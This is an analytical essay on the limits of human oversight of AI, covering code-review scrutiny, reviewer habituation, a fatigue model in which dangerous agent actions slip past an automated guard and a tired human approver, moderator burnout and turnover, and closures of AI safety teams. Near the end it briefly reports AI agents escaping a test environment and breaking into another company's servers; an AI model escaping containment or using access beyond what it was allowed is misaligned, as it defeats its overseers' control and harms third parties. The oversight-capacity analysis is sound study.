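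Despite all this, the usual signs of bad code didn't get worse. *Reverts*, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly as a share of all changes. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix within a week of merging an AI-written change than after other changes, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature. They seem to have been busier in general, without spending an unusual share of their time on repairs.

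### Whether the lost scrutiny mattered

The company may have lost something important that reverts and quick fixes don't reveal. Somebody has to notice a fault before anyone reverts it, and fewer people were looking. He and colleagues acknowledge that both measures miss production incidents, slow-burning defects and code that becomes hard to maintain. A steady revert rate also means more reverts in total when output grows. Bug fixes grew faster than any other kind of work. At April 2026 levels of AI use, developers submitted 2.6 times as many bug fixes as before, compared with 1.8 times as many changes overall. He and colleagues had no access to the company's issue tracker, so they can't tell whether those fixes repaired old faults or new ones that careful reviewers would have caught.

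There is a reasonable case that much of the old scrutiny was unnecessary. Even before the target, reviewers approved about half of all changes without comment, and most of these were presumably fine. Reviewers also didn't give AI-written code lighter treatment. He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the target was set, AI-written changes were as likely as others to get a human review, drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merge. If reviewers commented on the risky changes and let routine ones through, the company may have lost very little.

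Meta's experience partly supports this view. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that scores each change for risk and lets some low-risk changes through without a human reviewer. Developers reverted these changes a third as often as others, and the changes caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. But the system had picked them because they looked safe, so they should have had fewer problems with or without a human reviewer. The comparison shows that the system can identify safe changes, but not whether people would have caught the few bad ones that got through.

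Risk at Meta seems to be concentrated in a small share of changes. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the riskiest 10% of changes account for 60% of those that cause incidents. A change in that group is then about 13 times as likely to cause an incident as one outside it. Reviewers who spread their attention evenly over every change would waste most of it. However, the other 90% of changes would still cause 40% of incidents, so it would be risky for a company to stop checking them.

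Scrutiny per change clearly fell at the company He and colleagues studied, but their data can't establish whether this did harm. A company could find out by having people fully review a random sample of the changes that would normally skip human review. If reviewers examined 300 and found no serious faults, the true rate of such faults would probably be below 1%. That could still be too high at thousands of changes a month, but the company would at least have an estimate to use in deciding whether to let those changes skip review.

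### Reviewers who approve more over time

Reviewers can also become less careful through repetition. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for this in public software projects where AI coding agents had submitted changes. They studied 11,429 reviews over seven months in 2025 by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten such changes.

Yu and colleagues divided each person's reviews into ten equal groups, from earliest to latest. Reviewers approved 27.9% of changes in the first group and 42.4% in the last. Comments on particular lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review to 0.79. Comparing the first and second halves of each person's reviews gives a smaller rise in approvals, from 30.1% to 36.8%. Only 52% of reviewers became more approving, while 28% became less approving and the rest didn't change.

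Over the same period, the median delay between a change's submission and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Yu and colleagues suggest that changes were waiting longer while reviewers inspected them less. The delay can't confirm this, because it includes nights, weekends and time spent on other work. The question would be much easier to settle if the projects had recorded something like Meta's Eyeball Time.

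The obvious rival explanation is that the AI's code improved. All four of the main agents in the data received updates during 2025, and a reviewer should approve more when the code is better. Yu and colleagues ran several checks, but most of them don't rule this out:

- Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while approval of AI-written changes rose. This makes a general slide into leniency unlikely, but it is also what one would expect if only the AI's code had improved.
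- The typical AI-written change didn't get smaller, so reviewers weren't just seeing simpler work. But code can get better without getting shorter.
- Reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. Better code would produce the same pattern, because it gives reviewers less to comment on.

The most useful check is whether approvals rise with the calendar date or with a reviewer's experience. If better code explained the rise, approvals should follow the date, since everyone gets the improved agent at about the same time, whereas if habit explained it, they should follow the number of AI-written changes a person had already reviewed. Yu and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each of 343 reviewers and found that approval rose with experience for 65% of them and with date for only 46%. This favours habit, but experience and date increase together,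 and some of the models rest on as few as ten reviews, so they can't separate the two effects very reliably.

Results for individual agents are mixed. The approval rate for changes written by GitHub's Copilot rose by 9.1 percentage points, the only increase clearly above zero. The estimated increase for Devin, a rival agent, is 3.8 points, and its range includes zero. Among people who had reviewed more than one agent's work, the increases were similar for three of the four agents, which might suggest that the reviewers had changed more than the code had. But that comparison rests on only 75 pairs of reviewer and agent.

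Part of the rise in approvals could also come from reviewers learning that they were too suspicious at first. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, most respondents said they initially trusted AI-written changes less than human-written ones. Correcting that distrust can't easily explain the whole rise, because by June reviewers' approval rate was about 10 percentage points higher for AI-written changes than for human-written ones.

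The study is good evidence that approvals rose and comments fell, and moderate evidence that habit contributed. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of the code's quality. An office with its own archive could get one by taking a random sample of early and late submissions, removing the dates and earlier decisions, and asking fresh reviewers to look for faults. Fewer faults in the late submissions would at least partly justify the rise in approvals, while just as many would mean that reviewers had started letting more faults through.

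### When more human approvals make a system less safe

If attention falls with repetition, asking people to approve more of an AI agent's actions could make oversight worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models this with 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, such as deleting files or installing software. A program that Turan calls the guard scores each action for risk and sends only those above a cut-off to a human reviewer, as in Wang and Rachev's model.

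Turan assumes that the reviewer catches every dangerous action at first and then tires. The chance of catching one is

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

where n is the number of actions the reviewer has looked at so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer is perfectly reliable for the first 25 actions. After that, the chance of catching a dangerous one drops by two percentage points with each action, to 60% at the 45th and 20% from the 65th onwards.

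A dangerous action can get through because the guard never sent it to the reviewer or because the reviewer was too tired to notice it. As the guard sends more actions, fewer dangerous ones skip review, but the reviewer gets more tired and misses more of them, so safety first rises and then falls.

| Reviewer's capacity (C) | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
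|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In this model, safe actions do the damage because reviewing them prevents no harm and leaves the reviewer more tired when the next dangerous action arrives. Even an exhausted reviewer stops one dangerous action in five, and sending one more dangerous action always does more good than harm. Sending fewer actions therefore helps only if the guard is fairly good at recognising which ones are safe.

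Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to real people, and the rise and fall in safety follows directly from it. Nobody in the model takes a break or starts fresh the next morning. The set of actions is also deliberately difficult. Turan, who was the only labeller, marked 83 of the 125 as needing approval or blocking. Dangerous actions are likely to be much rarer in ordinary use. That would probably make the problem worse, since more of the reviewer's attention would go to safe actions and, as in baggage screening, people would be less likely to notice the dangerous ones. The table is a good reason to stop assuming that more approvals are always safer, but it doesn't justify setting a cut-off at 64%.

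An office could replace the assumed curve with its own by planting errors at different points in a shift and comparing the share that reviewers catch. It would need about 80 planted errors at each point to reliably distinguish an 80% detection rate early in the day from 60% late in the day. If approving an agent's action takes 4 minutes, reviewing all 160 would take less than 11 hours. At 4 hours a case, they would take the example office 640 hours, so this test suits people who approve actions much better than people who approve releases.

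### When more time would not help

Rest and shorter queues won't be enough if the reviewer is less skilled at the task than the AI. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) had more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers do professional tasks either alone or with one of thirteen language models. Experienced professionals graded the results out of 7. For analysis and writing tasks, Merali also graded the models' unaided output.

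People working alone on those tasks averaged 3.52. The weakest models scored about 3.3 to 3.7 by themselves and the strongest between 5 and just over 6, but people using either scored around 4.3. The models' own scores rose by about half a grade with every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them, while the scores of people using them did not improve. With the best models, participants' changes appear to have made good drafts worse.

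No queue was building up in this experiment, so a backlog can't explain the result. People could probably improve work only to a little above their own level, and often couldn't tell when a draft was already better than their replacement. Effort may also have affected the result, because Merali paid a flat $15 per task, which rewards finishing quickly, although a grade of 5 or more doubled the payment. The participants were also doing the work with a chatbot, which isn't quite the same as deciding whether to approve a finished piece. A reviewer who can only approve or refuse has less opportunity to spoil good work, but needs much the same skill to recognise it.

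Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and fail to check a strong model's work when they should. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, use a mathematical model to show that people who overrate an AI may reduce their own effort so much that a more capable system makes the overall results worse. This happens only over a certain range of capability, and the paper doesn't test it on real workers. If people judge the AI accurately, the combined results in the mathematical model keep improving as the AI does.

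A gap in skill may widen as reviewers do less of the work themselves. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that extended use of AI erodes the knowledge and critical habits that oversight depends on. They recommend rotating reviewers and having them keep practising the underlying skill. Their position paper draws on research in several fields but doesn't measure how quickly reviewers of AI agents lose ability. Still, an office that hires experts and then has them only approve AI output should expect some of their expertise to fade.

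An office can test whether time or skill limits its reviewers by giving them twice as long on a random half of the cases that contain planted errors. If they find clearly more of the errors with the extra time, they need more time per case, and more reviewers or fewer cases should help. If they find about the same number, the office needs better-trained reviewers, specialists in the kinds of fault they miss, or tests that don't depend on a person noticing the problem.

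## Estimating the capacity lost to burnout and turnover in content moderation

Better training and more time per case help only while reviewers stay in the job. When a reviewer resigns, an AI oversight office loses hours while the post is empty, and more while a successor learns the work. Content moderation is a useful place to study these losses because outsourcing firms employ tens of thousands of people to make quick, repetitive decisions under constant measurement. The evidence that many moderators are distressed is fairly good, but the evidence on how many leave is much weaker, so an oversight office has to estimate its own losses.

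### A moderator's shift

A post enters a moderator's queue after a user reports it or software flags it. Moderators typically have to work fast enough to meet a quota, and their employers also audit their decisions. *The Psychological Impacts of Content Moderation on Content Moderators* (Spence, Bifulco and colleagues, 2023) cites press reporting that moderators had to keep their accuracy above 95%, as judged by the company's own standards.

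Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas interviewed 16 moderators in India for *To let content be or not be* (2025) and watched some of the work by screen-share. According to the University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025), these moderators routinely received around 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift, which left 15 to 20 seconds for each. At 20 seconds per item, 1,500 items take 8 hours and 20 minutes, longer than the shift. A moderator who met a 95% accuracy target could still get 75 items wrong every day.

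Moderators coped by favouring items they could finish quickly. *Hard labour conditions of online moderators directly affect how well the internet is policed* (Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas, 2025) describes one who skipped posts flagged for "de-ranking", which makes a post less visible without removing it, because de-ranking took four steps in the software and removal took two. The skipped posts often stayed up until a colleague dealt with them. Another moderator's supervisor told her to clear every word that the software had highlighted in yellow, and she did so without considering the context. Skipping slow items raises one moderator's count without reducing the office's total work, and it leaves colleagues with a harder queue.

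Sixteen interviews can show how a quota changes moderators' decisions, but not how many of them work this way. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Within and Without*, based on 38 interviews from separate fieldwork in India, also describes quality and quantity targets and decisions made within a few seconds.

Quotas elsewhere range from 100 to 1,000 items a day, according to reports cited in *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (Gonzalez and Matias, 2024). One platform expected 900 videos a day at 15 seconds each, which would take less than four hours. A dating app allowed 100 seconds per profile, or about 290 profiles in eight hours. Part of the variation comes from what counts as an item, since a profile may contain several photographs and a page of text. An AI office shouldn't use any of these numbers as a target, and if it sets a quota, it should first check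 which cases reviewers would be tempted to skip.

### Burnout and trauma

*Burnout* is a response to chronic stress at work. Its usual signs are emotional exhaustion, cynicism and a reduced sense of accomplishment. *Post-traumatic stress disorder* (PTSD) follows exposure to death, serious injury or sexual violence. Under the standard American diagnostic manual, repeated exposure to images of these counts if it happens at work. People with PTSD have unwanted memories of what they saw, avoid reminders of it, and may be constantly on edge. A moderator can have both, but someone who checks only spam could burn out without seeing anything traumatic.

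*Online content moderators likely to experience burnout, study suggests* (Hindi, 2023) reports research that linked burnout among volunteer moderators, who run online communities without pay, to conflict with fellow moderators, lack of time and daily contact with toxic behaviour. Blurring violent images does not reduce conflict among moderators or give them more time.

Much of the available research can't separate burnout from trauma well. Gonzalez and Matias reviewed 143 papers that tested psychological questionnaires in related occupations, and found 12 questionnaires that researchers could adapt for moderators. Their review doesn't estimate how common harm is. They found serious gaps in testing in the regions where much of the moderation is done. They also point out that the Maslach Burnout Inventory, a widely used questionnaire, was meant for studying stress in organisations rather than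 for diagnosing illness. An AI office could therefore use it to compare teams or track changes over time, but not to diagnose a particular reviewer.

### How many moderators are distressed

Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) report some of the most careful measurements in *I've Seen Enough*. They surveyed 166 moderators, recruited through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines, and studied 19 moderators in the United States alongside 26 people who labelled data or provided technical support. About 26% of moderators in each group scored above the questionnaire's cut-off for probable PTSD. For depression, the shares were 48.5% in the international group and 42.1% in the American one.

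Trained interviewers then assessed the American participants and diagnosed current PTSD in only one of the 19 moderators, although five had scored above the questionnaire's cut-off. A headline figure of one in four may therefore greatly overstate how many moderators have PTSD. The interviews also found a current mood disorder, such as depression, in three of the 19 moderators and none of the 26 comparison workers. These numbers are very small, and nobody assessed the moderators before they took the job, so the study can't establish that moderation caused the difference.

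Moderators in Africa appear to be more distressed than moderators elsewhere. In *Beyond Content Exposure*, Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 134 current and former moderators and interviewed 15 of them. On a ten-question measure of distress, 55% scored in the two most severe categories. The average score was 21.9, about twice the 10.7 found in an earlier survey of 160 moderators on other continents. Abdelkadir and colleagues recruited through online groups for moderators, which may attract people with a grievance, so 55% shouldn't be taken as the rate for the whole workforce.

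Former TikTok moderators were more distressed than current ones, with average scores of 21.1 and 17.2 respectively. The job may do lasting harm, or more distressed moderators may be more likely to leave. Unemployment probably contributes too, since former moderators who had found other work scored about four points lower than those who hadn't, after adjusting for other factors.

Neither study measured burnout directly or followed people to see who resigned. Gauthier and colleagues also required participants to have done the work for at least three months, which excluded anyone who quit in the first few weeks. An office that surveys only its current reviewers will likewise miss those who have left, who may have been the worst affected.

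Turnover can also be low when reviewers are unwell. Several of the African moderators had moved to another country for the job, and their work permits then expired, which made even a visit home difficult. Chatterjee told the University of Queensland that high unemployment makes Indian moderators unlikely to complain. People who can't easily leave may stay for years while exhausted, and a capacity calculation would count their hours in full.

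### Turnover figures that depend on who counts

A lawsuit against TaskUs, a firm that supplies technology companies with moderators and customer-service staff, shows how much a turnover rate can depend on which employees it counts. When TaskUs went public in June 2021, it told investors that its 2020 attrition was 14.9% among employees with more than 180 days' service. The *Amended Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2022), filed by two investors, alleges that internal reports typically put the rate for the whole workforce above 40%, and that over half of employees left within their first 60 days. The plaintiffs' source was a former employee who had helped prepare the reports.

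Both rates could be correct. Suppose a firm has an average of 100 staff, of whom 80 have worked there for more than 180 days. If 12 of those 80 leave in a year, their turnover is 15%. If another 28 people leave in their first few weeks, the firm has lost 40 people, or 40% of its average headcount.

The case ended without a decision on TaskUs's true attrition rate. In January 2024 the court dismissed some claims and let others proceed, according to *Lozada v. TaskUs, Inc. et al*, a page by the investors' lawyers, BFA Law. Faruqi & Faruqi's *Securities and Exchange Act Claims Against TaskUs, Inc. Survive Motion to Dismiss* says investors could sue over TaskUs's unqualified claim of "low attrition", but not over the statement that specified 180 days. In the plaintiffs' *Memorandum of Law in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Final Approval*, Fonti, Kulesa and colleagues (2025) asked the court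 to approve a $17.5 million settlement and acknowledged that TaskUs still maintained its attrition was low compared with its competitors'. Nearshore Americas' *Metrics Manipulation* dates the settlement to December 2025.

Even a settled turnover figure for TaskUs would be a poor estimate of turnover among moderators. Quartr's *Taskus (TASK) Q4 2024 earnings summary* puts "trust and safety", the part of the business that includes moderation, at 25% of the company's 2024 revenue, so the company-wide rate probably reflects customer-service staff more than moderators. One moderator told Spence and colleagues that turnover was always higher on the more disturbing material, and much lower among people who handled bullying, election misinformation or adult nudity. That is plausible, but it is one person's impression, and none of these figures is a sound turnover rate for moderators.

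Headcounts alone don't show how many moderators resign. Spence and colleagues cite a figure of 15,000 moderators for Facebook and Instagram in 2021. If 6,000 of them had resigned and the company had replaced them all, the headcount would have stayed at 15,000. If the company had instead laid off 6,000 and nobody had resigned, the headcount would have fallen to 9,000. Readers can't work out turnover from staffing reports, such as those the EU's Digital Services Act requires of the largest platforms, without also knowing the numbers of resignations, layoffs and new hires.

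### What four departures cost

The example office can calculate its loss from the number of people who leave, how long each post stays empty, and how long a new reviewer takes to become fully productive. Suppose four of its ten reviewers leave in a year. Each post is empty for three months, and the replacement then works at half the normal rate for three more. The office loses 3 + 1.5 = 4.5 reviewer-months per departure, or 18 for all four. Ten posts provide 120 reviewer-months a year, so this is 15% of the office's capacity.

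In general, for a year's turnover:

share of capacity lost = t × (v + (1 − p) × r) / 12

where t is annual turnover, v is the number of months a post stays empty, r is the number of months a new reviewer spends learning, and p is their productivity during that time. Here t is 0.4, v and r are both 3, and p is 0.5.

The office's 250 review hours a week fall to an average of 212.5. The office still receives 200 hours of work a week, so utilisation rises from 0.80 to 0.94. By the queueing formula used earlier, the average wait rises from 2.6 working hours to about 12.

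| Reviewers who leave in a year | Capacity lost | Utilisation | Mean wait before review starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.80 | 2.6 working hours |
| 2 | 7.5% | 0.86 | 4.4 working hours |
| 4 | 15% | 0.94 | 12 working hours |
| 5 | 18.75% | 0.98 | 50 working hours |
| 6 | 22.5% | 1.03 | none; the backlog grows by about 1.6 cases a week |

These waits apply if departures are spread evenly, with one post empty and one new reviewer learning at any time. People often leave together, for instance after a reorganisation. If all four left on the same day, the office would have six reviewers for three months. They could finish 37.5 cases a week while 50 arrived, and the backlog would reach about 160 cases. For the next three months, the half-productive replacements would raise capacity to exactly 50 cases a week, so the backlog would stay the same size. The office would then need three more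 months at full strength to clear it. The annual loss of capacity would still be 15%, but applicants would face delays for nine months.

The calculation also leaves out the time experienced reviewers spend training newcomers. If each newcomer needs five hours of their time a week, capacity falls to 207.5 hours and the wait rises from 12 hours to about 21.

Recruits who leave early add to the lost capacity. Suppose half of all recruits quit after two months, which is roughly what the TaskUs complaint alleges. Each failed hire means another three months with an empty post and two months at half productivity, a loss of four reviewer-months. On average, one recruit would fail for every established reviewer who left. The yearly loss would rise from 18 reviewer-months to 34, and utilisation would rise to 1.12. But a turnover rate that counted only people with more than 180 days' service wouldn't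 change.

Layoffs need a separate calculation because nobody refills the posts. If the company cut two of the ten posts, capacity would fall to 200 hours and utilisation would reach 1. Two layoffs would therefore lengthen the queue more than four resignations. A manager who records both as "departures" could easily expect capacity to recover after layoffs when it won't.

An office that expects high turnover can plan for it by adding posts and recruiting sooner. With 15% of capacity missing, it needs 12 posts to have the equivalent of ten working reviewers. Filling each vacancy in one month instead of three would cut the average wait from 12 hours to about 5, even if just as many people left.

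### How departures cause more departures

Each resignation adds to the work of those who remain. When the example office is fully staffed, its ten reviewers each have 20 hours of cases a week. With four departures a year, the equivalent of 8.5 reviewers share the same work, at about 23.5 hours each, or 18% more. If the heavier load makes some of them leave sooner, the load rises again for everyone else.

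Whether departures level off depends on how strongly reviewers react to a heavier load. If each 20% increase in load led one more reviewer to leave per year, annual departures would rise from four to about 5.2 and then stop rising, with utilisation at 0.99. If each 10% increase had the same effect, departures would rise to nearly six in the first round, and the office could no longer keep up. Both response rates are invented, but in either case an office that looked manageable at a utilisation of 0.94 would end up at or near the point where the backlog grows without end.

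There is some evidence for the loop outside content moderation. Berkeley's research ethics board lost far fewer members after its staff took over part of the members' work. The resignations that Tate and Yang heard about among overloaded experts are also consistent with the loop. Neither account includes a measure of how much extra work it takes to make one more person resign. The link may be weaker for moderators who have few other jobs to go to.

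A manager can interrupt the loop of overwork and resignation by not passing a leaver's cases on to the remaining reviewers. The office could accept fewer cases until the replacement is trained, or tell applicants to expect a longer wait. Both are unpopular with applicants. But if the manager tries to spare them the delay by pushing the reviewers harder, the next resignation may make them wait even longer.

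### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Most advice on protecting moderators is sensible, but there is little direct evidence that it keeps people in the job. In *Behind the screen*, the European Union's workplace safety agency, EU-OSHA, recommends limits on exposure, adequate breaks, psychological support, better organisation of work and more involvement of workers. The studies by Gauthier, Abdelkadir and their colleagues can help rank such measures, but they only show which conditions are associated with distress and do not test what happens when an employer changes them.

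In Gauthier and colleagues' study, people who spent more hours a day on distressing material didn't have clearly worse PTSD or depression. But they typically saw it for four hours a day or less, possibly because employers already capped it. Abdelkadir and colleagues found that distress rose by about 0.9 points with each step up a seven-step scale of how often people saw harmful content. The two results are compatible if heavy exposure does harm and the caps kept most of Gauthier's participants below that level. A limit on exposure is therefore reasonable for anyone who handles graphic material, though an employer who already has one may gain little by tightening it.

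Blurring images reduces what a moderator has to see, so it could plausibly reduce intrusive memories. Gauthier and colleagues recommend changes to the display for this reason, but they didn't test any. Blurring can't relieve exhaustion from the quota, and it may add to the pressure if moderators have to spend part of their 15 seconds removing the blur.

Gauthier and colleagues also suggest rotating people to other work for weeks or months at a time. In the example office, giving each of ten reviewers one month a year away from cases would use ten reviewer-months. Since each departure loses 4.5 reviewer-months, rotation would have to prevent at least three of the four departures to avoid a net loss of capacity. The loss is much smaller if the office needs the other work anyway, such as training recruits or searching for cases that nobody referred. Rotation may be worth doing for reviewers'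 health even if the office loses hours.

Poor pay can make the psychological harm worse, since some moderators told Abdelkadir and colleagues that they couldn't afford help outside their employer's programme. Higher pay alone doesn't seem to prevent it. In Gauthier and colleagues' study, 58% of the American moderators earned at least $90,000 a year, while 79% of the international group earned $30,000 or less. Similar shares of each group still scored above the cut-offs for PTSD and depression, though the groups differed in many other ways. Neither comparison measured resignations, so higher pay could still persuade people to stay without improving their mental health.

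**Control and support.** Moderators who rated their workplace culture worse had more symptoms of depression in both of Gauthier and colleagues' groups. Depressed people may judge their workplace more harshly, and culture didn't predict depression three months later in the small American group. Still, the link fits a larger body of research in other occupations, where high demands combined with little control over the work tend to go with depression. Blackwell (2025) held workshops with 33 moderation professionals and, in *Content Moderation Futures*, partly blames the industry's failures on exploitative labour practices and chronic underinvestment.

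Support programmes have a mixed record. Moderators in Africa described their employers' wellness programmes as inadequate, but Abdelkadir and colleagues also cite a survey at an Asian outsourcing firm in which 60.6% of respondents said the wellness service made them feel valued or heard. Counsellors may help moderators cope with bad shifts, but they can't renew work permits or change targets.

Chatterjee and colleagues propose some cheaper changes to the work itself. Platforms could put the rules where moderators can quickly find them, and make each enforcement action take a similar number of steps, so that choosing the correct action doesn't slow moderators down. They also suggest a separate queue for each type of violation. Separate queues would probably speed up decisions, but they could leave the same few people with all the worst material, so a platform that uses them should rotate moderators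 between queues.

It makes sense for an AI office to start with workload and reviewers' control over their pace, because these matter whatever the reviewers look at. Exposure limits and blurring are worthwhile only for the minority who handle disturbing content.

### Which harms AI reviewers share

A minority of people who work on AI safety handle disturbing material. Abdelkadir and colleagues cite reporting that Kenyan workers labelled descriptions of sexual abuse and violence to help make ChatGPT safer. Gauthier and colleagues expect similar risks among red-teamers, who deliberately try to make AI systems produce harmful output. These people need the same protection as content moderators, even if their job titles refer to AI safety.

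Someone who approves code changes or an agent's purchase orders is unlikely to develop PTSD from the work, but moderators' burnout risks apply much more. Like moderators, these reviewers may spend all day on items chosen by software, at a speed they don't control, and never learn whether their decisions were right. *Engineered precarities* (2026), from Germany's development agency GIZ, argues that management by algorithm already makes conditions more precarious for both content moderators and the workers who prepare data for AI.

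Blame may be a heavier burden for AI reviewers than for moderators. Tate and Yang point out that an AI system can't be held accountable, so responsibility for its mistakes falls on people. They describe experts who used to contribute about 20% of the total effort by polishing a colleague's draft and now contribute more than 80%. These experts then have to put their names to work they didn't write and may not have had time to check.

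Tate and Yang also worry about where future reviewers will come from if companies stop hiring juniors. That could lengthen vacancies. If each empty post in the example office took six months to fill instead of three, the office would lose 30 reviewer-months to four departures, and utilisation would rise to 1.07.

An office should record every departure, including those in the first weeks, and note the person's type of work, how long the post stayed empty and how long the replacement took to reach full speed. A small office will learn its turnover rate only slowly. If four of ten reviewers leave in one year, the underlying rate could be from about 12% to 74%. Three years with the same result would still leave a range of 23% to 59%. The manager should therefore check whether the office could cope with two more departures than it expects.

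Exit interviews can provide information much sooner, especially if someone outside the reviewer's line of management conducts them. The interviewer should ask about the number of cases, the material, pay and blame, and whether anyone acted on the reviewer's decisions. Some people leave because they have too much to review, but a lighter caseload wouldn't keep those who leave because their objections change nothing, as some safety researchers at AI companies have done.

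## Telling overload from lost authority in closed AI boards and safety teams

The remedy for a closed review body depends on whether its members were exhausted or the company had stopped listening to them. Suppose an office examines 80% of the risky cases at its company and refuses the three quarters of those in which it spots the problem, but the company follows only half of its refusals. The office then stops 30% of risky cases. Hiring enough reviewers to examine every risky case would raise that to 37.5%, while persuading the company to follow every refusal would raise it to 60%.

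### Five questions about a closure

Five questions help to separate overload from lost authority:

- Did the body have a backlog? Its register would show one, and developers might have complained about waiting.
- Did members leave because of the workload? Exit interviews are the best source for this.
- Did the company overrule the body's advice, or act without asking for it?
- Did people object to who sat on the body?
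- Did the company move the work elsewhere? If so, it matters whether the new owner can still refuse a release.

A backlog or a series of resignations over workload points to overload, while overruled advice or disputes over membership point to conflict. Moving the group's work elsewhere is harder to interpret, because a company might do it to clear a bottleneck, save money or weaken a team that kept objecting.

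Public accounts probably understate overload. A company that closes a team has little reason to admit that the team was understaffed, and someone who resigns publicly may prefer to cite a principle rather than say they were tired. The lack of a reported backlog is therefore only weak evidence that there wasn't one.

### Google's and Axon's outside boards

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, a group of eight outsiders, in March 2019. *Your business needs an A.I. watchdog* (Candelon, Evgeniou and Courtaux, 2022) reports that the members were to meet four times a year without pay, and that Google dissolved the council after eight days, before it had met.

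The immediate cause of the council's closure was a dispute about membership. MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council* describes a petition by nearly 2,500 Google employees to remove Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on LGBTQ people, immigration and the environment. Another member, Alessandro Acquisti, resigned in protest. Google said the council couldn't function as the company had wanted in the current environment.

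Even if the council had survived, it would probably have been too small for the job. If each meeting had lasted a full eight-hour day, its members would have had a combined 256 hours a year, about what the example office has in a week. Irina Raicu, an internet ethicist at Santa Clara University, told MIT Technology Review that four meetings a year were unlikely to change the course of research or products. But more meetings wouldn't have settled who should be on the council. Candelon and colleagues also point out that nobody knew which projects it would monitor or which executive would act on its advice.

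Axon, which makes Tasers and other police equipment, had an AI ethics board that lasted much longer. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier report in *How to design an AI ethics board* that its eleven members met officially twice a year and had informal contact in between. Axon paid each member $5,000 a year plus $5,000 per meeting attended. In June 2022, nine of the eleven resigned after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them.

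The members added in their resignation statement that a majority of the board had voted only weeks earlier against a much narrower trial of the drones by police. Axon had therefore gone against the board's advice on that trial and then announced a larger project without consulting it. The resignations had some effect, since the company paused the project, but they also ended the board.

Axon later set up a new council to comment on a limited number of products "through a racial equity and ethics lens". The council has eleven members in the United States and seven in Britain, while the old board had eleven in total. Its remit is narrower than the board's, so the larger membership does not show that oversight at Axon grew.

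### Teams that companies cut or absorbed

In November 2022, days after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter laid off almost all of the team that studied the fairness of its algorithms. Musk was cutting about half of all staff and said Twitter was losing more than $4 million a day. The team had published research that embarrassed the company, but the cuts were so broad that its work may not have been the reason.

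In March 2023 Microsoft laid off the last members of its ethics and society team, which had helped product designers apply the company's AI principles. The layoffs were part of 10,000 job cuts, and Microsoft said it was still investing in responsible AI through other offices. The newsletter Platformer reported that the team had about 30 people in 2020 and that a reorganisation in October 2022 cut it to seven. The remaining members said the smaller team struggled to carry out its plans. They may well have been overloaded, but only because the company had moved their colleagues.

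Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of its members to the group building generative AI products. The company said they would continue to support responsible AI work. Business Insider had earlier reported that the team had little autonomy and had to negotiate at length to get its proposals implemented. From outside, such negotiations could look like a backlog, but an extra reviewer would not have shortened them.

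OpenAI closed three teams between 2024 and early 2026. In May 2024 it dissolved its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people, after both of the team's leaders left. The company said it would integrate the work across its research. Jan Leike, one of the two leaders, wrote that safety had become a lower priority than products and that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. The team lacked capacity, but because management allocated the computing power, the shortage was also a sign of the team's low standing. In October 2024 OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team when senior adviser Miles Brundage left, partly to publish more freely. In February 2026 it disbanded the small Mission Alignment team and described this as routine reorganisation.

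### OpenAI's reorganisations in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI put its safety and research teams under one leader. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reports that the chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who would fill the new post of vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems for two years, was leaving, and Saachi Jain took over temporarily. Stan counts the reorganisation as the second time in under two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader.

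A merger like this can bring safety staff into decisions earlier. But if the same person is responsible for both finishing a model and judging whether it is safe, a dispute between the two groups may never reach anyone above that person. Nothing in Stan's account suggests that a backlog prompted the change.

That same month, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In August, the Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, gives both the report and OpenAI's denial, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." OpenAI said it had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and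 for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story.

Both sides accept that senior staff within existing teams now own separate subjects, and nobody appears to have lost a job. They disagree mainly about how to describe the change. According to the newspaper's account, the company saw it as streamlining before selling shares to the public. Constantin objects that no single team now looks across all the subjects. That would be most serious for risks that span subjects, such as a model that could both plan a biological attack and hack a laboratory's computers, because each owner might reasonably leave half of the problem to someone else.

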